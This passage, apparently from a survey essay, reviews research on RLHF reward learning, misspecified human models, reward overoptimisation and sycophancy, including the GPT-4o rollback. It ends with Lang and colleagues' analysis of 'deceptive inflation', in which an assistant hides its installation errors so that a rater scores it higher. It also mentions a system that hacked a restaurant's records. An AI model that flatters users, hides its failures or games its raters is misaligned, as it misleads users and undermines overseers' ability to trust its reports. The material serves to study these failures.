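Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey what can go wrong at every stage. They sort the problems into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which a developer could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. By a count of their list, 13 problems are tractable and 10 are fundamental. They describe the boundary as soft and call several cases marginal. These are the ones that bear most directly on the human model:

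| Problem | Category | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better |
| Raters make simple mistakes | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions and quality checks help |
| Raters can't see everything that matters | Tractable | Developers can show them whatever the system observes |
| Raters can't judge very difficult tasks | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
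| Systems can mislead raters | Fundamental | Human fallibility remains, especially when training puts pressure on it |
| A reward function represents a person's values poorly | Fundamental (marginal) | Nobody can model context perfectly, and values may not fit a reward function at all |
| One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This limits AI alignment in general, not only RLHF |

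The first row is more optimistic than the impossibility results allow if read as a way to avoid normative assumptions. To choose less biased raters, a developer has to know which judgements are biased. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its contractors for agreement with its researchers' judgements. That may well have improved the data, but it made the researchers' judgements the standard. The problem is tractable in the sense that somebody can decide what counts as bias and act on that decision.

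The argument for the fundamental rows is partly empirical. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked machine-written summaries with unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They also give a numerical example in which raters have no bias towards any feature. The rater always scores actions of type A at 1. The rater scores actions of type B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlooks their merits in the other 60 per cent and scores them 0. A therefore wins 60 per cent of comparisons, although the rater's scores for B average 4. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices would put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Asking for scores instead of comparisons would fix this case, but people find it hard to put numbers on quality and do it inconsistently.

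Casper and colleagues also rewrite the usual mathematical description of feedback. The standard version assumes one person with one reward function, whose responses to examples include some random noise. Theirs has many people, each in a particular context, who see only a rendering of what the system did. This is more realistic, but a developer who adopted it would still have to decide in which context a person's response reflects their values.

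They expect RLHF to remain important and recommend several independent safety measures alongside it, since one may catch an error that another misses. They also warn that because RLHF trains systems to win human approval, many of its failures will be ones that people struggle to notice.

### Whether preferences are the right target at all

These criticisms still rest on the assumption that a better human model would bring the reward model closer to the truth. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right thing to look for. They call approaches "preferentist" if they treat people as roughly maximising a utility function and treat AI alignment as satisfying the preferences it represents. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces both RLHF and direct preference optimization to the economic theory of revealed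 preference. Direct preference optimization trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the criticism.

One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' arguments is that some options are not comparable. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A reward function can't express this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If Maria faced this decision and chose each country half the time, a Boltzmann model would give both the same reward. It would then predict that a slightly better salary in one country would make her more likely to choose it, whereas a person who finds the options incomparable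 may be as undecided as before.

Another argument is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and do so differently in different contexts. A record of what someone preferred leaves out their reasons, which a machine would need to extend the preference to a new situation in a way the person would endorse. Preferences also change, sometimes because people have learned something and sometimes because they have adapted to bad circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system also shapes them. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that changes what its users want until they are satisfied can score as well as one that respects them.

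On this view, better inference would only produce a more accurate estimate of the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard, and who may dissuade a user from hurting someone in anger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ordinary reward learning for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

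For inference, they also propose assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A learner that assumed this would treat Maria's habitual order at seven o'clock as a way of saving effort, and would give more weight to a choice she had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and doubted it. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out in practice, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals. The objection is strongest against a version that explains biases by the environment in which humans evolved. It applies less to a version that considers only the time and effort that thinking takes, but that version is also a normative assumption, since it takes for granted that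 longer thought brings people closer to what they value.

The case against preferences as a target is persuasive for a machine that would run large parts of somebody's life. But replacing preferences with a written standard removes less of the inference problem than it first appears to, because someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard. A rater asked whether an answer is what a good assistant would say can be swayed by a compliment just as easily as a rater asked which answer they like. The error is easier to catch with a written standard than with a private preference, because the standard is public and other people can show that the rater misapplied it to a flattering answer.

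### The reply that a reward model is only a training signal

Defenders of current practice can accept much of this and deny that it counts against them. They see a reward model as a training signal that developers use to push a system towards better outputs, not as a claim about what anyone values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to this view. They observe that raters usually judge something specific, such as how well a response follows its instructions, rather than expressing their preferences as end users. They conclude that RLHF, as developers use it, does not recover a "true reward function" in anybody's head, and they think the method is better than the language people use to describe it.

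Skalse and Abate likewise accept that inferred preferences needn't be true when they only help a machine imitate someone, but not when the aim is to understand what the person wants. Reward modeling falls between these uses, since developers want the model to help a system outperform its raters. Casper and colleagues also quote Christiano, who in 2023 presented RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems, rather than as a way to find out what people value.

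The reply works against the claim that RLHF rests on a false theory of human values, since an imperfect signal can still be useful if someone checks the resulting system. But it doesn't work against the flattery example. Training on the 2.5 makes the system more flattering and its answers worse, whether the number is an estimate of the rater's values or only a signal.

The reply depends on whether developers can check the finished system in a way that doesn't share the raters' errors. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a system on it and asking people whether they like the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two fail together. In the restaurant example, asking Dragan whether she is happy with her table would repeat the mistake, while a call to the restaurant would reveal it. Such outside checks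 exist for bookings and for computer programs, which can be run against well-made tests, but they are much harder to find for advice on whether Maria should leave her job.

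## How much does a wrong model of the human distort the learned reward?

Theorists have proved that small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the learned reward in some settings, but that a slight error can reverse the learned reward in others. The result depends on how one measures an error in the reward and which reward functions the learner considers. If small errors had only small effects, the impossibility results would matter little in practice, because developers would need only a roughly right account of how people choose, and each improvement to it would bring the learned reward closer to what people want. But even an excellent account of human psychology guarantees nothing when a slight error can reverse the reward.

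### Small biases that do great damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the policy the learner assumes with the policy the person follows. They measure the gap by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability and grows as the person more often takes actions the assumed policy makes unlikely. They represent the reward as a list of numbers θ and measure error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

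The negative result concerns tasks where an action is a continuous quantity, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any such task, any assumed policy and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed policy in every situation, but for whom the learner's error is more than half the largest possible. Each action in the demonstrations is the one that person is most likely to take, so the demonstrations are not obviously unrepresentative.

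In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). Small numbers earn the most reward if θ is near 0, and large numbers do if it is near 1. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is true unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person overvalues a tiny interval around one number by a factor of a billion. If that number is 1 and the learner sees the person pick it, the learner infers that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0.

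The two policies are still close because the interval is so narrow. If it is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number from it about three times in 10,000. A set of demonstrations taken entirely from that interval would almost never occur, which is why Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. The construction also puts the bias exactly where the data happen to lie, and there is no reason to expect that of a real bias.

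### When the error stays in proportion

The positive result needs an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Plot the logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to an action against the reward numbers θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Hong and colleagues then prove that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence between the real and the assumed policy, averaged over the situations the person actually meets.

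Suppose there is plenty of data. The learner picks the reward that best fits the data under the assumed policy. No reward can fit the data better than the person's real policy does, and the true reward fits worse than the real policy by exactly D. The learner's choice therefore fits better than the true reward by at most D. The fit falls off at least quadratically away from the learner's choice, so a true reward at distance d from that choice must fit worse by at least cd²/2. Hence cd²/2 is at most D.

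The assumption roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The assumption can fail in settings as simple as a nine-square grid. Hong and colleagues describe one in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

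They also bound D for particular biases. If a person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

The bound is linear in the size of the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. The paper's test grid has five actions, a goal worth 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the learner assumed 0.98 and the person's factor were 0.97, the formula would guarantee only that D is below 500, which is too loose to be informative. The case for optimism therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

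Those experiments began with three small grids in which an agent could settle at a nearby square worth 1 or take a riskier route to the goal, whose value the learner had to infer. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies. The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a pad and the learner infers the pad's position. There the simulated players misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game.

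To collect real human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a simplified version of the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined records and treated it as the true human. They then tested human models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. The reward error shrank gradually as the share of the human policy increased.

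This is good evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the constructed one, but only in a very easy setting, where the learner was given the form of the reward and had to find only one number. Also, the better human models were better because they contained part of the right answer, which developers don't have.

### Measuring the error by what it does to decisions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by the distance between two lists of rewards, because doubling every reward changes the list a lot but no decisions, while reversing the sign of some tiny rewards barely changes the list but reverses every decision.

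They use a distance called STARC instead. To calculate it, one removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, rescales what is left to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if the STARC distance is small.

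Suppose Maria chooses every evening between cooking, getting a takeaway and skipping dinner, and these are truly worth 10, 6 and 2 to her. Because she faces the same choice each time, removing the irrelevant part of the reward means subtracting the average.

| Learned rewards (cook, takeaway, skip) | Ordinary distance from the truth | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 4 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 9, 7, 2 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
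| 6, 10, 2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 11.3 | 1 |

The ordinary distance treats the harmless doubling in the first row as slightly worse than the complete reversal in the last.

The reassuring result does not hold under this measure. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does under Boltzmann rationality, even a very small difference between two policies does not guarantee a small error in the reward. Suppose Maria can only cook or get a takeaway, and cooking is worth 0.02 more to her. She will cook on 50.5 per cent of evenings. If the learner estimates 49.5 per cent, it infers that she prefers the takeaway, and the STARC distance is 1.

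In absolute terms this mistake barely matters to Maria, because she hardly cares which she gets. But the measure rescales every reward function to the same length, so it counts the mistake as the worst possible error. Skalse and Abate agree that rewards near zero are not very worrying in themselves, but they prove that excluding small reward functions doesn't restore the guarantee. A reward function can be arbitrarily large and still consist almost entirely of potential shaping, with only a small part that affects decisions.

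### Which mistakes each human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used a stricter test. It counts a human model as robust to a mistake only if the learned reward is exactly as good as the true one for a given purpose. One version of the test requires both rewards to lead to the same best policies. A more demanding version requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can't reach the best one.

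They compared three human models: optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality and *maximum causal entropy*, which describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly.

| Assumed human model | Mistakes it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Mistakes it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong estimate of how random the person is |
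| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong estimate of the weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality performs best, which partly justifies developers' use of it. It can work even when people's errors don't follow its formula. Maria could make wild mistakes, or be much more careful on some days than on others, and the learner would still find what is best for her if the best choice is also her most frequent one. Habitual mistakes break this condition.

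Getting the level of randomness, β, wrong is also harmless as long as its sign is right, because β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

### One small case: a wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to. In the 2022 analysis this meant only that the learned reward would not be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate guessed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. Their 2024 theorems show that this is not guaranteed. However small the mistake, the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

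A version of their three-state example shows how. Maria can either order a takeaway, which is worth 1 immediately, or cook, which is worth u now and v in the next step, when she eats the meal. The true values are u = 0 and v = 2, and her discount factor is 0.9, so cooking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.8 more than the takeaway. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, she cooks on about 69 per cent of evenings.

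The learner sees those 69 per cent but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. Every pair of rewards with u + 0.91v = 1.8 fits the data perfectly.

| Inferred u (cooking) | Inferred v (the meal) | Value of cooking at 0.91, as assumed | Value of cooking at 0.9, her real factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| −71 | 80 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| −91.02 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

The top row is almost exactly right. In the bottom row, an error of 0.01 reverses the decision, so a machine that applies Maria's real discount factor to the inferred rewards ranks the takeaway, at 1, above cooking.

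To do so, it needed rewards of −91 now and 102 in the next step, which almost cancel, for a woman whose real rewards are 0 and 2. A learner that prefers small rewards, as Ng and Russell's did, would choose something close to the top row. Some uses of the reward also wouldn't expose the error, since a machine that planned with a discount factor of 0.91 in the same kitchen would still recommend cooking. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a human model fail. They suggest limiting the reward functions that a learner may consider, but warn that the true one must remain among them. This is difficult because people do accept large sacrifices now for large benefits later, as when they train for a career.

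Their example of a wrong belief about what actions lead to is a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any rightward movement and −1 for any leftward one. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right yields an average reward of 1 under both functions and trying to go left yields −1, so the agent behaves identically under either. On firm ground, where the agent always goes where it means to, the two functions reward opposite directions. A learner that is wrong about the ground can therefore infer the reverse of what the agent wants.

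Even a perfectly specified learner can infer rewards that give the wrong answer when the environment changes. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, rewards of −90 and 102 fit Maria's behaviour as well as the true rewards of 0 and 2. If the meal takes one step longer to arrive, cooking is still worthwhile under the true rewards, at 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, but is worth about −7.4 under the inferred ones.

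Hong and colleagues bounded the damage from a wrong discount factor, whereas Skalse and Abate proved that there is no useful bound. The results are compatible because their settings differ. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward and that strong log-concavity holds. In their tests, the learner had only one number to find, so it could not infer huge rewards that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and say that Hong and colleagues' assumptions are obscure or fail in most real cases. The results therefore differ because of how flexible the reward function is and what makes the learner choose one of several rewards that fit equally well.

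### Attempts at better human models

Researchers have tried to reduce the error in the human model, either by building in known biases or by learning the biases from data. For example, much behavioural research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over each later one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) worked out how to infer rewards from agents who discount in roughly this way, according to Skalse and Abate.

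A simple hyperbolic formula divides a reward by 1 plus the delay in hours. Suppose cooking is worth 10 to Maria an hour after she starts, and a takeaway is worth 6 straight away. At seven o'clock cooking is worth 10/2 = 5 and the takeaway 6, so she orders the takeaway. At noon, looking seven hours ahead, the takeaway is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and cooking 10/9 = 1.11, so she plans to cook. A learner that assumed a constant discount factor would have to treat her change of mind as noise, because constant discounting never produces this kind of reversal. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting could explain both the plan and the order with the same two rewards. The formula doesn't determine whether Maria's noon judgement or her seven o'clock judgement should count.

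Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases instead of assuming them, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. They learned the human model and the reward in separate steps. Hong and colleagues say Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, and Skalse and Abate say the approach met significant practical obstacles. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which implies that some assumption must come from outside the data.

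Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) returned to building biases into the human model, and tested many that behavioural psychologists have described. According to Skalse and Abate, the study found that a wrong human model could cause large errors in the inferred reward and that making the model more accurate reduced them, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' tests. More surprisingly, Hong and colleagues mention that a learner with a correct model of a person's irrationality can infer the reward better from that person than from a perfect expert.

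Maria's dinner shows one way this can happen. If she were perfectly patient and always cooked, the learner could infer only that she values cooking more than a takeaway. If she discounts hyperbolically, so that she plans to cook but then orders, a learner that knows the discounting formula can infer more. Her plan at noon implies that cooking is worth at least 9/8 as much as a takeaway, and her order at seven implies that it is worth at most twice as much. But if the learner is wrong about which bias she has, it will draw conclusions that are just as precise but false.

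*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* replaces the usual formula for how raters compare clips with one in which a rater judges how good the actions in a clip are for the agent she imagines will carry on afterwards. In a simplified setting with noiseless raters, if her estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) compared with the policy that the best possible beliefs would produce. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, that bound is 10δ.

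The same work tested the idea with simulated raters on a seven-by-seven grid. The reward was +200 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling off a cliff and −1 for each step. The agent's moves had a fixed level of randomness, and the raters assumed a level that might be wrong.

| Randomness the raters assumed | Return when the real randomness was 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
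| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with correct beliefs about the agent's randomness got the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. But when the real randomness was 0.1, raters who believed the agent was flawless did better than raters who were right. When the agent was flawless, believing its randomness was 0.5 did less harm than believing it was 0.3, so a bigger mistake about the agent didn't always do more harm.

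In one study, human participants compared pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it crash, and a third had watched no introductory video. Those who saw the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. Only 146 of 259 recruits passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 people per group and only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that people's beliefs about the car affect their choices, but weak evidence about the size of that effect.

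As far as these accounts show, none of this work trained a language model with a richer model of the human. In 2025, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* still described the standard approach as one in which people judge only what happened in the output they see, and gave InstructGPT's training as an example. The richer human models have not replaced the simple formula in the main products.

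### What carries over to language models

The theorems about discount factors and environments concern inferring a reward from a sequence of actions. They don't apply when a rater compares two finished answers and the reward model gives each one a single score, because there is nothing to discount and no later state to predict. They become relevant if developers infer what users want from long records of their behaviour. They may also matter when a rater judges an agent's half-finished work, because she has to guess what the agent will do next.

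The result about randomness carries over only if raters are equally consistent about everything. If they judge factual errors more carefully than tone, assuming a single level of randomness gives facts too much weight relative to tone, because under the formula more consistent choices imply a stronger preference.

Boltzmann rationality tolerates almost any error that leaves the best option the most popular, but this result is harder to use because the theorem assumes unlimited data about every option. Developers have comparisons of only a limited number of answers. Training then moves the system towards answers that no rater has compared with anything. The scores of those answers depend on how the neural network generalises, which none of these theorems describes.

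Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply directly to neural networks, because their scores are not log-concave in their internal parameters. But it can be applied to a simplified reward model that adds up weighted features, such as accuracy and flattery, to show where trouble is likely to arise. Suppose two answers differ in flattery, by one unit, in only one comparison in a hundred, and raters are otherwise close to undecided. The curvature c in the direction of flattery is then about 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, so the bound allows the squared error in flattery's weight to be up to 800 times the average divergence D. A human model with a divergence of 0.001 would look excellent in any test of overall accuracy, yet the error in the flattery weight could be about 0.9. That error hardly matters in the raters' data, where flattery rarely varies, but training on the learned reward would magnify it.

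## Do reward models fail where the theory says they should?

In the flattery example, a reward model learned its raters' bias and training then magnified it. Since 2022, researchers have looked for failures like this in real language models, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its main product because of one. The impossibility argument concerns errors that raters make, which more comparisons from the same raters don't remove. Some of the failures researchers found don't bear on this argument, because a reward model can also go wrong when it is too small or fitted to too few comparisons, even if every rater is perfect.

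### Failures that would occur with perfect raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a reward model fails when there is no human error. They replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of these labels and optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

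They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the true score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original one, so that d grows as the system moves further from where it started. The gain in the true score, R, fitted these formulas:

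- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much true quality the optimisation gains at first, and β how quickly further optimisation destroys it. According to the formulas, the whole gain is gone at twice the distance where it peaks for best-of-n sampling, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

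Gao and colleagues think the fall in the true score comes mostly from answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and the system will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Ordinary random noise added to the true score wouldn't explain the fall, because optimisation would waste some effort on the noise but the true score would keep rising.

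The remedies are the usual ones in machine learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons led to higher true scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and fit a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final score βd ln k higher, assuming α and β stay the same. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which agents did badly when people gave all their feedback at the start.

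*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for how the loss depends on the number of comparisons. It also cites a 2024 result in which the true score rose and then fell in the same way when developers trained directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

These results neither support nor weaken the impossibility argument, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues named the mismatch between raters' labels and what people intend as a further source of overoptimisation, and cited Armstrong and Mindermann for the harder part of it. They called leaving this mismatch out the main limitation of their study.

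### Raters who reward agreement

The best-documented error that comes from raters is *sycophancy*, in which a system seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

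To find out whether raters were part of the cause, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels. This model was right on 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of being chosen, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

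No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.24 under the Boltzmann formula, but training can still magnify a bias this small.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which learned from both human and AI judgements. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

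Crowd workers, five for each pair and without internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their errors came from not knowing which answer was true, not from being flattered. Asking more people helps with such errors only when most people are right. If workers judge independently, a majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time when each worker is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 41 per cent of the time when each is right 45 per cent of the time.

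Optimisation had more mixed effects than the flattery example suggests. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased some forms, but the system was already sycophantic before it began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. The clearest sign of a fault in the reward model came from a harder test, which used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a system instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent with an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth.

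### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found the same problem in ChatGPT after releasing an update to the model behind it, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

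Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

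OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the same events, attributes the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

Casper and colleagues had warned about this case in 2023, when they observed that human approval often serves as both the training signal and the test. Users' ratings helped to train the update, and users' reactions then persuaded OpenAI to release it. The people who noticed the problem were judging the model by a written standard of good behaviour that already discouraged sycophancy. But the episode is weak evidence about the exact cause, since OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the user ratings. It also supports the narrow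 view, because people corrected the system within days.

### Whether sycophancy has shrunk

The newest measurements show that sycophancy persists, but not whether it is declining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available versions of models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Every version with later training did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

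The later stages include both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and training on preferences. The result therefore shows that post-training causes this behaviour, but not that training on preferences does. Yao and colleagues also found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, which is another reason not to treat sycophancy as a single effect of reward models.

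These results are hard to compare with those of 2023. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that researchers measured sycophancy in five ways and never tested whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Yao and colleagues tested open models, while Sharma's team tested mostly commercial ones with other questions. These studies therefore cannot establish whether the leading commercial assistants of late 2026 are less sycophantic than those of 2023, but they do rule out the claim that developers in general have solved the problem.

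### Raters who miss part of what happened

A rater can want the right thing, reason well and still reward the wrong behaviour because she can't see all of it, as in Dragan's example of the system that hacked a restaurant's records. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It assumes that a rater sees only an observation of what the system did, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what actually happened. She then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using the reward she expects given her belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes she sees everything, so it trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to her.

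In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 to the user and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the error messages. Lang and colleagues leave the size of the extra penalty for hiding errors open, and 1 is the value that matches their experiments. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers.

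Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that the rater, seeing no message about it, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure. A successful installation is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so she values the silent log at their average, −2. A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the value she assigns from −4 to −2, even though it lowers the true value from −4 to −5.

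| Chance of success | Rater's suspicion of a silent log | Assistant's behaviour | True expected reward | How good it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Install CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
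| 10% | 90% | Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first three rows, RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors. If the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability s, she values it at 1 − 6s on average, compared with −4 for a visible failure. Showing the error therefore earns more reward only if s is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

A more suspicious rater is not always better off. In the last three rows, CUDA will probably fail, so stopping is best. But stopping leaves a silent log, which this rater distrusts, so RLHF trains the assistant to make a pointless attempt in full view to show that it has nothing to hide.

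Lang and colleagues describe two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the system raises its apparent performance by making the rater overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the system gives up true reward so that the rater underestimates its performance less. Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where what happened fully determines the observations. It shows that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

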